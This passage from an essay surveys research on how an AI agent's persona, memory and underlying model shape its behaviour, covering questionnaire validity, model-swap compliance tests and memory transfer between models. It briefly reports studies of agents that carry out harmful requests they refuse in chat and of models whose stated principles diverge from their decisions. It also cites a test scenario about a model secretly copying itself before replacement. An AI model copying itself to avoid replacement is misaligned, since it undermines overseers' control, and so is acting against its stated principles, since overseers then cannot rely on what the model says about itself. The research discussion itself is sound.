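If the setting changes behaviour this much, a personality test in a plain chat may not predict what an agent does at work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) make a similar argument about safety in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, and extend it to any attempt to infer a deployed agent's behaviour from a model's answers about short scenarios. Such inferences assume that a model's answers carry over to its behaviour inside a scaffold, an assumption they call scaffold-generalization.

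They see four reasons for doubt. First, a questionnaire contains the relevant facts in a few lines, while an agent has to find them among everything else it receives. In their example, a model is told in a questionnaire that a newer version will replace it tomorrow and is asked whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent would have to pick up the same news from one email among lunch plans, office chat and a fire-safety policy. Second, an agent builds up a course of action from many small steps instead of choosing from a list of answers. Third, it receives feedback after each step and can adapt. Fourth, the scaffold adds memory and planning prompts, which change how the model reaches a decision.

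These differences make the inference risky, but they don't prove that it fails. If every agent were somewhat less patient than its answers suggest, we could still use the answers to judge which of two agents is more patient. Some of the evidence that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite, such as models scoring higher once they have tools, is about ability and has little bearing on character. Their strongest evidence is that models which refuse harmful requests in a chat often carry them out as agents. They call the evidence preliminary and regard the question as open.

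The objection is stronger for some tests than for others. A questionnaire given to the bare model leaves out John's description and memories, so it can reveal little about him. Alisch and colleagues tested copies that had both, which removes much of the difference in inputs, but a copy answering questions outside its world still gets no reaction from its neighbours. Their restarts suggest that this can matter, because the persona prompt had nearly as much effect as the memories in the tests but much less in the live world. Test answers also may not predict behaviour. The agents built from interviews matched people's survey answers fairly well but could not predict their choices with real money.

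### Keeping the text and replacing the model

John could also keep his description and all his memories but run on a new underlying model. Developers routinely replace an agent's model when a company releases a better one or withdraws the old one. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) holds that the agent survives, because it consists of its identity, memory and code. That definition may be a reasonable way to decide which system should inherit John's name and unfinished work, but we can't use it to predict whether the new John will be as patient as the old one.

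Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested this for one trait, willingness to follow rules under pressure. They write an agent as A = (M, Σ, P), where M is the model, Σ the persona and memory, and P the task and its instructions. They kept Σ and P fixed and switched M between GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

The persona was an assistant that treated rules as non-negotiable. Its memory consisted of three incidents in which it had resisted pressure to cut corners, such as a manager's request to skip a verification step. The agent first explained how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. It then chose an action in a workplace scenario and could revise that choice after somebody objected. Another model judged the answers. The 5,760 runs covered twelve regulated fields and included reruns of each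 model with the same text, to measure how much its decisions varied by chance, and runs without the persona and memory.

Some changes of model altered the agent's decisions significantly, and others made no measurable difference. The agent promised to comply under all three models, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed any change. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young warn about this gap between stated principles and decisions, which appeared here even though the agent answered with its persona and memory in place. Kang and colleagues also cite an analysis by Zhao and colleagues of 345,000 agent runs on 80 models, in which the models' self-reported traits correlated only weakly with their behaviour.

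The persona and memory greatly raised compliance on one model but had a negligible effect on the other two. Kang and colleagues propose a test of whether the text or the model has more influence after a change. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent follows the rules 90 per cent of the time on the old model. On the new model, it follows them 70 per cent of the time with its persona and memory and 60 per cent without them. The 70 per cent figure is 20 points from the old model's result but only 10 from the new model's result without the persona and memory, so the model has more influence than the text.

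The test can mislead if both models would follow the rules without the text. If the old and new models follow them 90 per cent of the time with or without the text, the agent seems to have kept its character, but the text had no part in it. The test would work better with a persona unlike the models' defaults.

Kang and colleagues wrote the memories themselves rather than having a model write them. In ordinary use, when an agent's model is replaced, the new model inherits notes that the old one wrote. Goyal and Ray (2026) tested this case in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each model wrote notes on the same 48 invented histories, then answered factual questions from its own notes and from the other model's.

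Llama's accuracy rose by 9.91 percentage points when it read Qwen's notes, and Qwen's fell by 13.28 points when it read Llama's, probably because Qwen took better notes. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6 per cent of the evidence needed for the answers, compared with 64.5 per cent for Llama's. When the models instead filled in records with fixed fields, such as a project and its deadline, exchanging them made almost no difference.

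Goyal and Ray tested facts with right and wrong answers, not personas, but their result suggests that an old model can keep influencing an agent after its replacement, through what it wrote down. The loss can also be permanent. When they tried to repair inherited notes using only the notes, accuracy never reached 90 per cent of what the new model achieved with its own. When they rebuilt the notes from the original history, accuracy reached that level in 34 of 48 cases in one direction. A fixed form would preserve John's job and address very well, but it would record his fondness for Eddy only if somebody had added a field for it.

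### Why the scaffold has no fixed percentage

It is tempting to combine these results into a single figure for how much of an agent's character comes from its scaffold. Suppose that persona and model each raise or lower the length of a post by a fixed amount. The persona's share of the variance is then

share = V(persona) / (V(persona) + V(model))

where V(persona) is the variance of the averages across the personas tested, and V(model) is the same for the models. The Moltbook experiment provides rough numbers. The averages for the default agent and the four personality files have a variance of 6,829, and those for the five models have a variance of 2,469. The persona's share is 6,829 / 9,298, or 73 per cent. If Wilson and colleagues had left out Oracle and Explainer, V(persona) would have been 267 and the share about 10 per cent. Every remaining agent would have written exactly the same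 posts.

The choice of models to compare matters as much. Alisch and colleagues ran their ordinary personas on other models from the start and counted each agent's regular partners, meaning agents it was in contact with for at least seven hours in a row. Out of a possible 49, the average was 3.2 on Qwen, 2.6 on Llama 4 Scout, 23 on GLM-4.5-Air and 39 on Gemini 3.8 Flash. The model's effect on sociability would therefore have looked negligible in a study of only Qwen and Llama but very large in a study of only Qwen and Gemini. GLM and Gemini were each run in only one world, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

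The choice of tasks affects the calculation in the same way. In Wang and colleagues' games, persona explained up to 64 per cent of the variance in a measure within one story, but far less across all three stories. If all three had been murder mysteries, the story would probably have explained very little of the variance, and persona would have appeared to have a large effect.

Anything that all the agents have in common adds nothing to the variance between them. The transplant study used only one model, Qwen, so the model's share of the variance is zero, even though every agent needed Qwen to produce text. Similarly, if John, Isabella and everyone else in Smallville are courteous, courtesy explains none of the variance between them, even if a visitor would notice it first.

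The formula also assumes that a persona has the same effect on every model, but Kang and colleagues found that the effect differs between models. If a text raises compliance on one model and does nothing on two others, we can only state its effect for a particular model, because an average over the three would be wrong for each of them.

A larger experiment could measure such combinations by crossing three personas with three sets of memories, three models and three tasks, and running five copies of each combination, or 405 agents in all. Comparing copies of the same combination would show how much results vary by chance, which would help identify texts that work on one model and fail on another. The experiment's percentages would still apply only to the personas, memories, models and tasks tested. A developer about to move John to a new model would learn more from running him in the pharmacy,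 with his own memories, on both the old model and the new one.
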